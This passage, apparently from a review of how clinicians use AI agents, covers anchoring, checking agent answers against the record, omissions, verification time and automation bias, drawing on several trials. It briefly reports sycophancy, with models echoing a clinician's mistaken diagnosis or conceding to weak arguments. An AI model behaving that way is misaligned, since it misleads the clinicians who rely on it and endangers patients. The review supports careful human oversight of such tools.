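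Leaving the doctor's opinion out of the first request is simpler. The doctor still has the list, so the 20 points that a good list adds aren't lost. If the doctor has already written down the right diagnosis, the agent adds nothing by repeating it. A hospital can measure how much its own agent echoes the clinician's opinion by running perhaps 50 past cases through it twice, with and without that opinion, and comparing the answers.

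### Does it matter who gives the advice?

Recent evidence suggests that doctors are no warier of an AI's advice than of a colleague's, though such wariness might protect them from anchoring. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty evaluated consultation advice, the kind a specialist gives another doctor about a patient. They rated AI-generated advice as highly as a human specialist's, and adopted recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they believed the source was an AI or a human.

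Earlier experiments with chest X-rays found more mixed attitudes. In *Do as AI say* (Gaube and colleagues, 2021), human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it had the AI label, while physicians with less expertise in X-rays made no such distinction. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) used only correct advice, and physicians rated it higher when it had the AI label.

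In the 2021 study, wrong advice made physicians' diagnoses less accurate whether it was labeled as coming from a person or an AI. Radiologists had a lower opinion of the AI, but that didn't change the overall result. A hospital therefore shouldn't expect doctors to check an answer just because it is labeled "AI-generated".

Treating the two sources alike is reasonable if they are equally reliable, but equal adoption rates can't show that they are. How each adviser reached the opinion also matters. A specialist who has examined the patient may have information that neither the doctor nor the agent has, while an agent that has read the doctor's note may have added nothing to it.

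### Do the errors compound?

In late 2026, W. Michael Brode published a review in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that is pessimistic about pairing clinicians with chatbots. According to Seugling (2026), in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, Brode argues that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add to each other instead of cancelling out. Bihorac (2026) reports in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* that Brode recommends that clinicians form an assessment before consulting AI, and asks developers to build that opportunity into their software.

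AI models make some of the same mistakes as people. This is one of two reasons to doubt the usual hope that a doctor and a machine have different weaknesses and so will catch each other's errors. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) reports a study in which several cognitive biases were often stronger in AI models than in practising doctors. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, a Mayo Clinic team that traced GPT-4's reasoning about cancer patients' notes found errors in 23% of its interpretations. The most common were anchoring and confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits an existing view).

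The other reason is that the clinician and the model can mislead each other. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (2026) describes a loop in which a clinician's mistaken diagnosis steers the model, and the model's confident answer then seems to confirm the diagnosis. This leaves the clinician more sure of the mistake than they would have been without the second opinion.

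The evidence supports this argument if "compound" means that a doctor and an agent together catch fewer errors than two independent assessors would. The overlap in the 70-clinician trial is what we would expect from the second column of the swollen-ankle table.

In the same trial, physicians' average score rose from 75% without the agent to 82% with it, even though the AI had seen their answers and often repeated them. More than four cases improved for each one that got worse. The 12 that got worse are still a concern, and experiments with planted errors show that wrong advice can lower doctors' scores.

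Averages also obscure where the harm occurs. In the experiments by Lopez and colleagues, sharing the doctor's list did harm when the doctor had missed the right diagnosis, which is when a second opinion could help most. The loss was nearly 30 points with GPT-4o. This part of the compounding problem had largely disappeared with the best models they tested, but shared biases and shared gaps in the record remain.

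There is less evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepared patients for specialist visits. Researchers who tried to tell from doctors' notes whether the doctors had had the chatbot's help did little better than chance, and they found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This counts against the fear that doctors will copy whatever the agent writes. But the analysis wouldn't detect a handful of diagnoses anchored on the chatbot's work, and the notes would look the same if the doctors had barely used that work.

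*Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* summarises an article in which Rodman and Zwaan object to judging a model by its biases at all, because a biased model can still be useful. They prefer to ask whether a clinician with the model reasons better than a clinician alone. That is the right test for whether to use an agent, but it helps less in deciding how to use one, because an arrangement can pass the test and still waste much of what the agent could have contributed. The risk of compounding biases is a good reason to keep the two opinions apart at first, but not to do without the second one.

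### Commit first, then consult

The direct evidence for having the doctor go first is weak. In the 70-clinician trial, having the AI go first worked at least as well. Bihorac describes another experiment, in which 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became steadily less reliable. Recording their own judgement first didn't improve their overall accuracy. Committing to an answer might even backfire if it makes a doctor defend that answer.

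But the opinions weren't independent in either group of the 70-clinician trial. In one group the physician saw the AI's answer first, and in the other the AI saw the physician's. The AI was also considerably better than the physicians on these six cases, so moving towards its answer usually improved theirs. Written cases contain everything needed to solve them, whereas in a clinic the doctor may know something the agent doesn't. A doctor who reads the agent's answer first may never mention that information.

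The best arrangement is probably for the clinician and the AI agent to each commit to an answer before seeing the other's. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* also suggests this, as an idea that still needs testing. Bihorac would ask vendors to demonstrate it with a real case before a hospital buys their product.

Trainees may need an agent that asks them questions before it offers a diagnosis, not just a blank box to fill in. Bihorac describes a study of Chinese medical students in which some worked with an AI that asked them to explain their reasoning and gave no answers. A week after the tools were withdrawn, 24.6% of these students solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of those who could get answers from AI and 9% of those who had worked alone. This result comes from only one case.

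Physicians in the AI-second group, who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, spent about eleven and a half minutes on each case. That was roughly a minute more than the AI-first group, though the difference could be chance. Doctors don't have time to do this for every minor complaint, but it makes sense for a new and unexplained symptom, a patient who has come back with the same complaint, or a diagnosis that would lead to risky treatment. The hospital should choose these triggers in advance instead of relying on doctors to ask for a second opinion when they feel unsure.

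For the woman with swollen ankles, the procedure could go like this:

1. **Commit in writing.** Before opening the agent's answer, the doctor writes the most likely diagnosis, the main alternative and the next step: "Probably amlodipine. Possibly heart failure. Switch the drug and see her in three weeks."

2. **Consult without giving the answer away.** The doctor asks what could explain the swelling and what counts against each possibility, and doesn't mention amlodipine as the suspect.

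3. **List the disagreements.** The agent puts heart failure first, and the doctor puts the drug first. They should also compare the facts behind their answers. Both have ranked kidney disease low because of the February blood test, so their agreement on that point is really one old result counted twice.

4. **Settle each one with a new fact or test.** The doctor asks when the swelling began and checks when she started amlodipine. The blood test that the agent suggested can make heart failure much less likely if it is normal. A fresh kidney test would reveal the fall in her filtration rate, and a urine test for protein would help to show whether her kidneys are causing the swelling.

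5. **Escalate if no fact or test settles it.** The doctor asks a colleague, who should hear the patient's story and see the results before hearing either opinion.

Software can easily undermine the first two steps. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* (2026) points out that doctors who use a separate chatbot have to summarise the case for it, which makes them think the case through. An agent inside the EHR can present a recommendation before the doctor has done any of that thinking. For the cases on its list, a hospital could have the software hide the agent's opinion until the doctor has saved their own.

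The agent also must not see the doctor's opinion before it replies. If the doctor saves "probably amlodipine" in today's note, the agent will find it when it searches the record, even if the doctor deliberately left it out of the question. The software should store the opinion separately until the agent has replied. Older notes are harder to deal with, because another doctor's guess at a diagnosis in March can anchor both the doctor and the agent in December. The agent could produce its first list from symptoms, medicines and test results, and only then read earlier doctors' conclusions.

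Step four rules out arguing with the agent to settle a disagreement. Lopez and colleagues found that some models readily changed their answers when a simulated clinician disagreed, while others kept theirs, and that bad arguments could sway even models that were otherwise resistant. An agent's concession is therefore weak evidence that the doctor was right. One physician in the 70-clinician trial did better by going back to the facts. The AI had stated that a patient had a fever, and the physician pointed out that the case didn't include one. The recorded temperature of 99.6°F (37.6°C) settled the question because it was below the usual threshold for fever.

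A disagreement doesn't need a test right away if the doctor would treat the patient the same way whichever answer is right. If the patient could deteriorate before a result comes back, the doctor should call the colleague straight away and order the test in the meantime.

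## Checking an answer against the record and its sources

Two independent opinions can still rest on the same bad fact, as the doctor's and the agent's did with the February kidney result. Clinicians also ask agents many questions that are purely about facts, where there is no second opinion to compare. Either way, someone has to check the answer against its sources, and it helps to do so in a fixed order:

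1. Restate the question as the decision that depends on it, such as "What dose should she take from today?"
2. Open the provenance link behind each fact that would change the decision if it were wrong, and leave the others closed.
3. Confirm that the fact belongs to this patient, and find out when somebody measured or observed it. That may be long before the date of the note it appears in.
4. Redo any calculation with a separate calculator, using the values just confirmed.
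5. Look for what is missing.

The order matters because a clinician who redoes a calculation with unchecked numbers only confirms the agent's arithmetic.

Restating the question is useful because agents sometimes misread it. *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel) describes an assistant that runs inside Epic at Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. The assistant misunderstood a doctor who asked about a patient's "treating ophthalmologist", meaning the outside specialist who had referred the patient. When geriatricians used it to collect data for a bleeding-risk score, it found the raw data but didn't recognise that one item in the score refers only to active bleeding. A doctor who redid the sum without looking up that item's definition would have got the same wrong score.

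### A correct citation and a wrong dose

The following case is illustrative. A woman of 78 takes rivaroxaban, a blood thinner, because she has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Her doctor asks the agent what dose she should take. That depends on how well her kidneys work, which doctors estimate from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail to remove it. The Cockcroft–Gault equation for a woman is

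clearance (mL/min) = 0.85 × (140 − age) × weight (kg) ÷ (72 × creatinine (mg/dL))

The agent finds a weight of 68 kg and a creatinine of 0.9 mg/dL, and calculates a clearance of about 55. It then cites the US drug label, which sets a dose of 20 mg once a day for a clearance above 50 and 15 mg for 50 or below. It recommends 20 mg.

The answer uses a weight and a creatinine that are 20 months old, although all its links work, its numbers match the record, its arithmetic is right and the agent has read the label correctly.

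| | Values the agent cited | Current values |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 68 kg | 52 kg |
| Creatinine | 0.9 mg/dL | 1.4 mg/dL |
| Clearance | about 55 mL/min | about 27 mL/min |
| Dose on the US label | 20 mg | 15 mg |

The recommended dose is a third higher than the label allows for her, which increases her risk of bleeding. A doctor who opens the links only to see whether the numbers match will find nothing wrong. The doctor finds the error at the third step, when checking the dates and searching for newer values. Either new value alone would change the dose, since her clearance would be about 42 with only the new weight and about 36 with only the new creatinine.

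The fourth step can go wrong if the checker skips the calculation and uses the estimated filtration rate that laboratories usually report with the creatinine. The label's thresholds use Cockcroft–Gault clearance, which takes weight into account, while the usual laboratory formula does not. If this woman had lost weight and her creatinine had stayed at 0.9, the laboratory's figure would still be about 65, which would seem to support 20 mg, but her clearance would have fallen to 42.

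The corrected answer of 15 mg still leaves out two problems that the agent's links don't cover. The more important one is that she has lost nearly a quarter of her body weight and half her kidney function in 20 months, and the doctor needs to find out why. The other is that the main trial of rivaroxaban for atrial fibrillation excluded patients with a clearance below 30, so there is less evidence for the 15 mg dose in someone like her, and the doctor may want to reconsider the drug.

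Software that specialises in doses wouldn't necessarily help, because even a perfect dose checker would approve 20 mg for this woman if somebody gave it her old weight and creatinine. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports that a dose-verification tool outperformed general AI models, but the research was by the tool's maker, Doximity, a clinical AI company with an obvious interest in that result.

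### What links can expose

Links work well for catching invented facts. If an agent makes up a drug reaction, the claim will either have no link or link to an entry that doesn't mention the reaction, and a clinician can see this in seconds. This makes links a natural way to meet FDA's condition that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation. However, links don't reveal omissions, so a clinician could check every link in an answer and still not know that it left out a relevant fact.

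When a citation in Duke's Scout links to a note, it shows the relevant passage on what Duke calls an evidence card, so the clinician doesn't have to search a long document. Saint-Luc's assistant in Brussels lists the documents it consulted for the whole answer, with titles and dates, and the clinician can open them inside Epic. Scout's design makes it quicker to confirm a particular claim, but Saint-Luc's list gives the clinician a better chance of noticing that the assistant didn't consult a particular document.

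That matters because the Brussels assistant reads only part of a long record. For each question, it loads up to 20 of the hospital's own documents, within a limit of 50,000 characters. It also takes the ten most recent discharge letters, consultation reports and imaging reports from the regional network. During the pilot, one doctor noticed that it seemed to have imaging reports but no pathology reports. The hospital found that its software hadn't indexed the pathology results correctly. Ideally, an agent would provide both kinds of link and list the sources it searched without finding anything.

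The pilot's users gave reasons for 16 of their negative ratings. Six were for omissions and only one was for a hallucination. These numbers are small and probably understate omissions, because a doctor can report a missing fact only after learning of it some other way. The hallucination was a statement that doctors were considering palliative care for a patient. The record didn't mention this, but the treating physician said it was true and that nobody had written it down yet.

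In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues split five of Scout's outputs into 187 claims and had a language model compare each one with the patient's chart. The model flagged 17 as unsupported. When people checked all 187 by hand, they found that 11 of the 17 were supported and that the model had missed no errors. Two of the remaining six were true but lacked a proper citation, which leaves four wrong claims, or about 2%. One type of error was an outdated fact that a newer document contradicted, as in the rivaroxaban case. The reviewers found no claim that Scout had invented from nothing.

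The false alarms also cast some doubt on the error rates for ChatEHR, which Shah and colleagues estimated with a similar automated method. Those rates add up to 2.33 unsupported claims per summary. If two-thirds of those claims were false alarms, as at Duke, the true figure would be about 0.8. The Duke result comes from five outputs of a different tool, too few to justify that correction, but hospitals shouldn't compare such rates without checking some of the flagged claims by hand.

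### How often something serious is missing

The latest version of NOHARM, the benchmark of specialist consultations, gives the best idea of how dangerous omissions can be. Among general models, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 8.9% for GPT-5.5 to about 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026, *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*). Clinical tools that search the medical literature did better, and newer models may too.

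GPT-5.5 gave nine potentially harmful answers in every 100. If omissions made up the same share of its severe errors as they did across all the systems tested (more than 80%), about seven of those nine would be harmful because of something they left out, and checking every link would catch two at most. The true share of omissions is probably a little lower for GPT-5.5, because they made up a smaller share of severe errors in the stronger models.

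*First, do NOHARM* also gives reasons not to treat these figures as rates of harm to patients. Three physicians rated every plausible action for each case, and an error counted as severe only if all three agreed, which is a demanding standard. But a language model then graded the answers strictly, and often scored an action as omitted when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a practising doctor might well add without being told. The cases were also hard enough that a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for help. Most health questions are easier, so Klaus and MacCarthy's conclusion that GPT-5.5's health answers could cause severe harm almost one time in ten is too broad.

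Having no answer may also be worse than having an imperfect one. On the benchmark, doing nothing had more potential for harm than any of the models. A patient who waits months for a specialist could be better off with an agent's incomplete plan, as long as the doctor treats it as incomplete.

A randomised study from the same project offers some help with finding what is missing. In it, 101 American generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases, two with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. AI assistance improved their plans, but they often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added everything it recommended, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their own plans or GPT-5.4's, so the physicians and the model had evidently missed different things.

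Committing to an answer first, as with a second opinion, therefore also helps doctors find omissions, because they can compare their own list with the model's. A second model can provide another list. When the researchers had one model review another's answer, results were on average only 2.6 percentage points better than when a model reviewed its own. Using a strong model as the final reviewer mattered more.

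For questions about the record, a doctor can check every answer against the same short list: allergies, current medicines, latest weight and kidney function, results still pending, and care at other hospitals. This takes less than a minute. For the woman on rivaroxaban, the list would lead the doctor to her new weight even if the agent's answer hadn't mentioned weight.

### When an error becomes history

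All these checks depend on the record being right. AI increasingly writes part of the record, so an agent may be relying on another agent's mistake. In *AI in Clinical Practice*, a set of presentations from an April 2026 National Academies workshop, Lee calls this "laundered history". An AI system makes an error in a note, a doctor signs the note, and the next AI summary presents the error as confirmed.

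Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist at the University of California, San Francisco, gave an example at the same workshop. She and a patient had decided to stop tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, because of serious side effects. The AI scribe, software that drafts a note from the recorded conversation, wrote "Continue tacrolimus."

Suppose a hurried doctor signs that note. A month later, an agent summarises the record and lists tacrolimus as a current medicine, with a link to the signed note. Another doctor pastes the summary into a referral letter. The specialist's agent now finds two documents that agree, and can cite both. Each link leads to a document that a doctor has approved, but the claim about tacrolimus comes from one wrong sentence in the signed note.

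Copying can also make an old fact look new. If last week's note repeats the weight of 68 kg, an agent can cite that note, and the link will show last week's date. This is why the third step includes checking the date of the measurement.

To check a fact like this, a clinician has to trace it past the notes to its original source. For a medicine, that could be the pharmacy's dispensing record or the patient, who can say whether she still takes it. For a weight, it is the reading from the scales. Agreement between notes is evidence only if their writers learned the fact independently. The clinician should also correct the original note, or the next summary will repeat the error.

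Hospitals could make this easier by marking text that AI drafted and by having agents prioritize measurements and dispensing records over notes that repeat them. Lee and Yazdany offer an argument and an anecdote but don't measure how often errors spread this way. Still, errors can spread this way wherever a hospital has both an agent that reads notes and a scribe that writes them, as many now do.

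### When checking uses up the time saved

Duke's trial of Scout provides the best evidence on task time. Gao and colleagues recruited 20 people, including physicians, trainees and transplant coordinators, to complete tasks from their usual work, such as preparing a cancer case for discussion. Each person worked through ten patients' charts, five with Scout and five with the EHR alone, in random order. This crossover design largely cancels out differences between fast and slow workers. Senior physicians then scored the results without knowing which method had produced them.

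| | EHR alone | With Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time per case | 9.7 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Perceived workload, out of 100 | 33 | 24 |
| Accuracy, out of 10 | | 0.20 points higher, not significant |
| Completeness, out of 10 | | 0.84 points higher |

The gain in completeness is a reason to worry less about omissions, because people who search a chart by hand also miss things, apparently more than people who used Scout. Participants nevertheless thought they had done slightly worse with Scout. Gao and colleagues suggest that finding the facts yourself gives you a confidence that reading someone else's summary doesn't.

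The trial was small, with only two participants in most specialties. Duke built the tool it tested, and the physicians who scored the work had designed the tasks. But a saving of 38% is large, and the six minutes include writing the request, waiting for the answer and any checking the participants did. They had instructions to verify their work, though the trial doesn't report how many citations they opened.

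They can't have opened them all. The five outputs that Duke checked by hand averaged 37 claims. At 20 seconds per claim, checking every one would take over 12 minutes, longer than doing the whole task without Scout. The 3.6 minutes that Scout saves is enough for about 11 more checks. The rivaroxaban answer needs only three, for the weight, the creatinine and the label, plus half a minute with a calculator. Scout can therefore save time only if clinicians check just some of the facts, and they need to choose the right ones for it to be safe.

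Stanford hasn't measured how much time ChatEHR's chat panel saves. Shah and colleagues assume that each query saves ten minutes of searching. For 100 daily users making three queries each, that comes to 50 hours a day, or about $2.2 million a year. Three minutes of checking per query would reduce the saving to 35 hours a day, and ten minutes would eliminate it. Some users expected citations, which would have made checking quicker.

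Checking unreliable drafts can take more time than the drafts save, even if each check is short. In Stanford's early pilots, two-thirds of the pre-visit summaries for an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable, but only an eighth of the shift summaries for nurses were. Suppose reading a draft takes one minute and a usable draft saves five. Over 24 drafts, the clinic's doctors would save a net 56 minutes and the nurses would lose nine. These pilots date from 2024, and newer models would probably do better. A hospital can do the same calculation with its own figures before it extends a tool to a new task.

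The Brussels study shows that clinicians want such a tool, but it didn't measure time or patients' outcomes. In the one-month pilot, 18 of the 28 physicians used the assistant daily and five stopped after trying it. After the hospital opened it to all staff, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations between May and October 2025. About 37% of the conversations were searches for specific information, 27% were summaries, and 11% were requests for help with a clinical decision. The assistant probably saves time, since people wouldn't keep using a tool that wasted it. But it could be saving time because users skip the checks, and the hospital would have had trouble finding this out because users rated fewer than 1% of answers.

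### Directing review to the weakest evidence

If clinicians can't check everything, software could direct them to the answers most likely to be wrong. The AMIE study in Boston found that an agent's stated confidence is a poor guide. In November, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead asked whether the agent had collected enough evidence to support any diagnosis, in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*.

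Their agent ran on Qwen3.5-4B, a model small enough for a hospital's own computers. It took a history from a simulated patient, ordered tests and reached a diagnosis. The software then hid the diagnosis and the reasoning, so that a persuasive argument couldn't influence the score. It gave the same model only the history, examination, laboratory results and imaging, and asked it to rate how sufficient they were on five levels, from "not sufficient at all" to "fully sufficient". The software read the probability the model assigned to each level rather than just its choice, corrected for its general preference for some options, and averaged the results into a score between 0 and 1.

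The ranking worked very well on 551 cases of seven common acute conditions. The agent was right in 84% of all cases and in 98.9% of the half with the highest scores, where it made three wrong diagnoses in about 275 cases. The other 85 errors were in the lower-scoring half, where the agent was wrong in nearly one in three cases. A clinician who reviewed only that half would see 97% of the errors, compared with about 50% in a random half. Running the whole consultation five times and looking for agreement worked equally well but took five times as much computing.

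The results were weaker elsewhere. For 599 cases of acute abdominal pain, the top half was 96.7% correct. Qiu and colleagues required statistical confidence that the true rate was above 95%, and this margin was too thin, so their procedure switched to the five-run method. On cases from many specialties, where the small model was right less than half the time, the procedure sent every case to clinicians. It did the same for liver cancer cases with missing imaging. In such cases, repeated runs can produce the same wrong diagnosis each time, so agreement between them doesn't show that the diagnosis is right.

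The procedure would let the highest-scoring cases through with no clinician review. Hospitals could instead use the same ranking to decide how thoroughly to check, with all five steps for the lower-scoring half and a quick look at dates and the standard list for the rest. Nobody has yet shown that this works for questions about a patient's record, because Qiu and colleagues tested only diagnoses.

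It would also miss the rivaroxaban error. The agent had a weight, a creatinine and the drug label, so its evidence would look sufficient, and the answer would probably fall in the half that gets less attention. A simple rule would do better. The EHR stores weight and creatinine as dated numbers, so ordinary software can compare the value an agent cited with the latest one and warn the doctor if they differ. A hospital could apply that rule to every answer that includes a dose, whatever its score, and use the ranking to divide the clinician's remaining time.

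## Why clinicians accept wrong advice, and what reduces it

A physician can open the right source, read it and still accept a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

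The citations mattered most when the physician and the AI disagreed and one of them was right:

| | Physician thought a citation supported the AI's answer | Physician thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong at first: switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| AI wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Trusting an answer with a supporting citation was sensible, because the AI was right on 93% of questions where most raters found such a citation and on 66% of the others. But physicians also gave up 15 of 23 right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. These figures don't prove that the citations caused the switches, because physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. The second row also covers only 48 decisions.

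### Fluent text

People learn to treat fluency as a sign of competence. This mostly works with other people, because it is hard to write a clear, well-organised explanation of a low sodium level without knowing the medicine. A language model writes equally well when it is wrong, so its fluency is a much less useful sign.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used a dermatology tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. Participants with more clinical training were much less swayed by fluent explanations, but they were still swayed. This is what we would expect if people judge an argument by its style when they can't judge its content, which is more often the case for family doctors than for specialists.

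Asking an agent to explain itself is a poor safeguard. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two studies of this. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that visual explanations of the AI's reasoning didn't eliminate the harm.

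### A long run of right answers

Suppose a doctor gets 20 answers a day from an agent, or 400 over 20 working days, and checking each one properly takes two minutes.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Wrong answers per month | Checking time per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 20 minutes |
| 1% | 4 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 33 hours |

With the first agent, the doctor sees two errors a day and soon learns what they look like. With the third, the doctor sees one every ten weeks, so spending 33 hours checking to find it feels like a waste of time, though it is a waste only if the error is trivial.

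The doctor's impression of the agent also depends on how carefully the doctor checks. If an agent is right 99% of the time and a doctor misses half its errors, the doctor will think it is right 99.5% of the time, and may then check even less. This impression goes uncorrected until a patient is harmed and somebody traces the harm to the agent's answer.

A better agent is still usually safer, because it makes fewer errors for clinicians to miss. A department could end up worse off only if it had been catching nearly all of the old agent's errors. For example, if the old agent made 100 errors and the department caught 95, it missed five. If the better agent makes ten errors and the department catches only four, it misses six.

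There is some experimental evidence that clinicians become less vigilant when an AI's early advice is right. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, includes an experiment in which mammogram readers came to trust an AI because its early suggestions were right. Their accuracy fell sharply when later suggestions were wrong. Sánchez classes this evidence as preliminary because it comes from a simulated reading session.

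### Time pressure

A clinician in a hurry has less attention for checking. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed over-reliance largely to where people direct their attention, and found that people are especially likely to skip an independent check when they have a lot else to think about.

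In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells, once alone and once with AI advice, with a time limit on some of the estimates. The AI improved their performance overall, but wrong advice led them to reverse correct judgements at a rate of 7%. Time pressure didn't raise that rate, though it appeared to make the resulting errors worse, because hurried experts gave the AI's number more weight.

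For example, suppose two experts would each correctly estimate 30% on their own, and the AI suggests 60%. An expert who gives the AI a third of the weight will answer 40%, and one who gives it half will answer 45%. Both have followed wrong advice, but the second is further off. The result may not apply to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to prescribe a drug. More experienced experts depended less on the AI. Experts who felt more confident while using it depended on it more, so a reviewer's confidence is not reassuring.

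### Shared responsibility

When several people check the same work, each can assume that another will catch any mistakes. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a ClinicalTrials.Veeva registration for a trial in Pakistan, lists this diffusion of responsibility as a likely cause of automation bias, along with fatigue and pay that rewards speed. Diffusion of responsibility is a plausible cause, but the trial didn't measure it.

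Suppose a doctor and a pharmacist would each catch 70% of wrong doses. If they work independently, 9% get past both. If each is less careful because the other is there, and each catches only 40%, then 36% get through, more than the 30% that one careful checker would miss. An agent that cross-checks prescriptions can have the same effect if the doctor comes to think of checking as the software's job.

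Legal risk may also lead clinicians to accept wrong advice. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research finding that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. This gives an unsure doctor a reason to go along with the agent, as the experiments with mock jurors also suggested.

### The Lahore trial

In the summer of 2025, a team led from the Lahore University of Management Sciences tested whether doctors who had studied AI's weaknesses would still follow its mistakes (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The 44 participants were registered physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

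Forty-four physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary reference sources and, if they chose, read GPT-4o's recommendation for each case. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to get the unmodified recommendations. For the other 22, they planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

Three physicians scored each answer without knowing which group it came from. According to the plan in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), participants earned points for up to three plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, their final diagnosis and up to three next steps. A participant who accepted a wrong diagnosis could therefore lose points on several parts of the score, so the simpler score for the final diagnosis is a useful check on the main result.

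| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Final diagnosis score | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate how much the errors lowered scores, because half of the second group's cases had no errors in the advice. If that group scored 84.9% on its three cases with sound advice, it averaged about 62% on the other three, a fall of 23 points. NEJM Clinician notes that around 70% of the participants in each group chose to consult the advice. If the errors affected only those participants, their scores fell by about 33 points. Both estimates are rough, since a physician who noticed one error might also have started to distrust good advice.

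The scores in the second group also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 30.5 points compared with 19.7. Lower averages on three cases can't explain all of the extra variation, so the wrong advice probably made some answers much worse and had no effect on others.

Half of the AI recommendations that one group of physicians could open were flawed, yet both groups consulted the AI about equally often. This suggests that many physicians didn't realise how bad the advice was. They were free to ignore it and had other sources to check it against.

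The trial had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether physicians given partly wrong advice did worse than they would have alone. Its error rate of one in two is also far higher than in any product a hospital would buy. At an error rate of 5%, a 23-point fall on each flawed case would lower the average score by only a little over one point. But doctors who rarely see errors might follow wrong advice more readily, because they have less reason to be suspicious. The trial is better evidence about what happens when the advice is wrong than about the net effect of having an agent.

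### A wrong label and 223 physicians

Clinicians can over-rely on AI even when it produces no fluent text. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians, in which the AI supplied only a label. The physicians were asked to imagine treating an invented disease with a drug of unproven effectiveness. Each saw 60 patients, one at a time. The AI had labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

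The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
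| Drug works: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Drug useless: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Drug useless: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

The physicians knew nothing else about the patients, so it was reasonable to believe the labels at first, but they were wrong to keep believing them after 60 results. Vinas and colleagues suggest that the physicians' own choices distorted what they saw. In the first experiment, the physicians treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw 19 of them recover. They treated about 17 of the others and saw 12 recover. The recovery rate among treated patients was 70% in both groups, but the larger number of recoveries in the "highly sensitive" group is more memorable.

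The wrong labels came to look accurate because the physicians had given more of the "highly sensitive" group a drug that worked. About 65% of that group recovered, counting treated and untreated patients together, compared with 48% of the other group. An agent that wrongly calls some patients poor candidates for a treatment could produce misleading evidence for its own advice in the same way. A clinician would have to compare patients who got the same treatment to discover the error.

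Physicians who viewed AI more favourably, or trusted this particular system more, did not follow the labels significantly more than others did. A hospital therefore can't assume that sceptical doctors will make better reviewers.

The task was much simpler than medical practice, with no histories, no test results and only two possible decisions. The participants were recruited through an online platform and said they were doctors. They weren't told whether the AI had been validated, and a label marked "experimental" might have had less influence. The effect may not be specific to AI, because an earlier version of the experiment, which used members of the public and labels that didn't mention AI, had much the same result.

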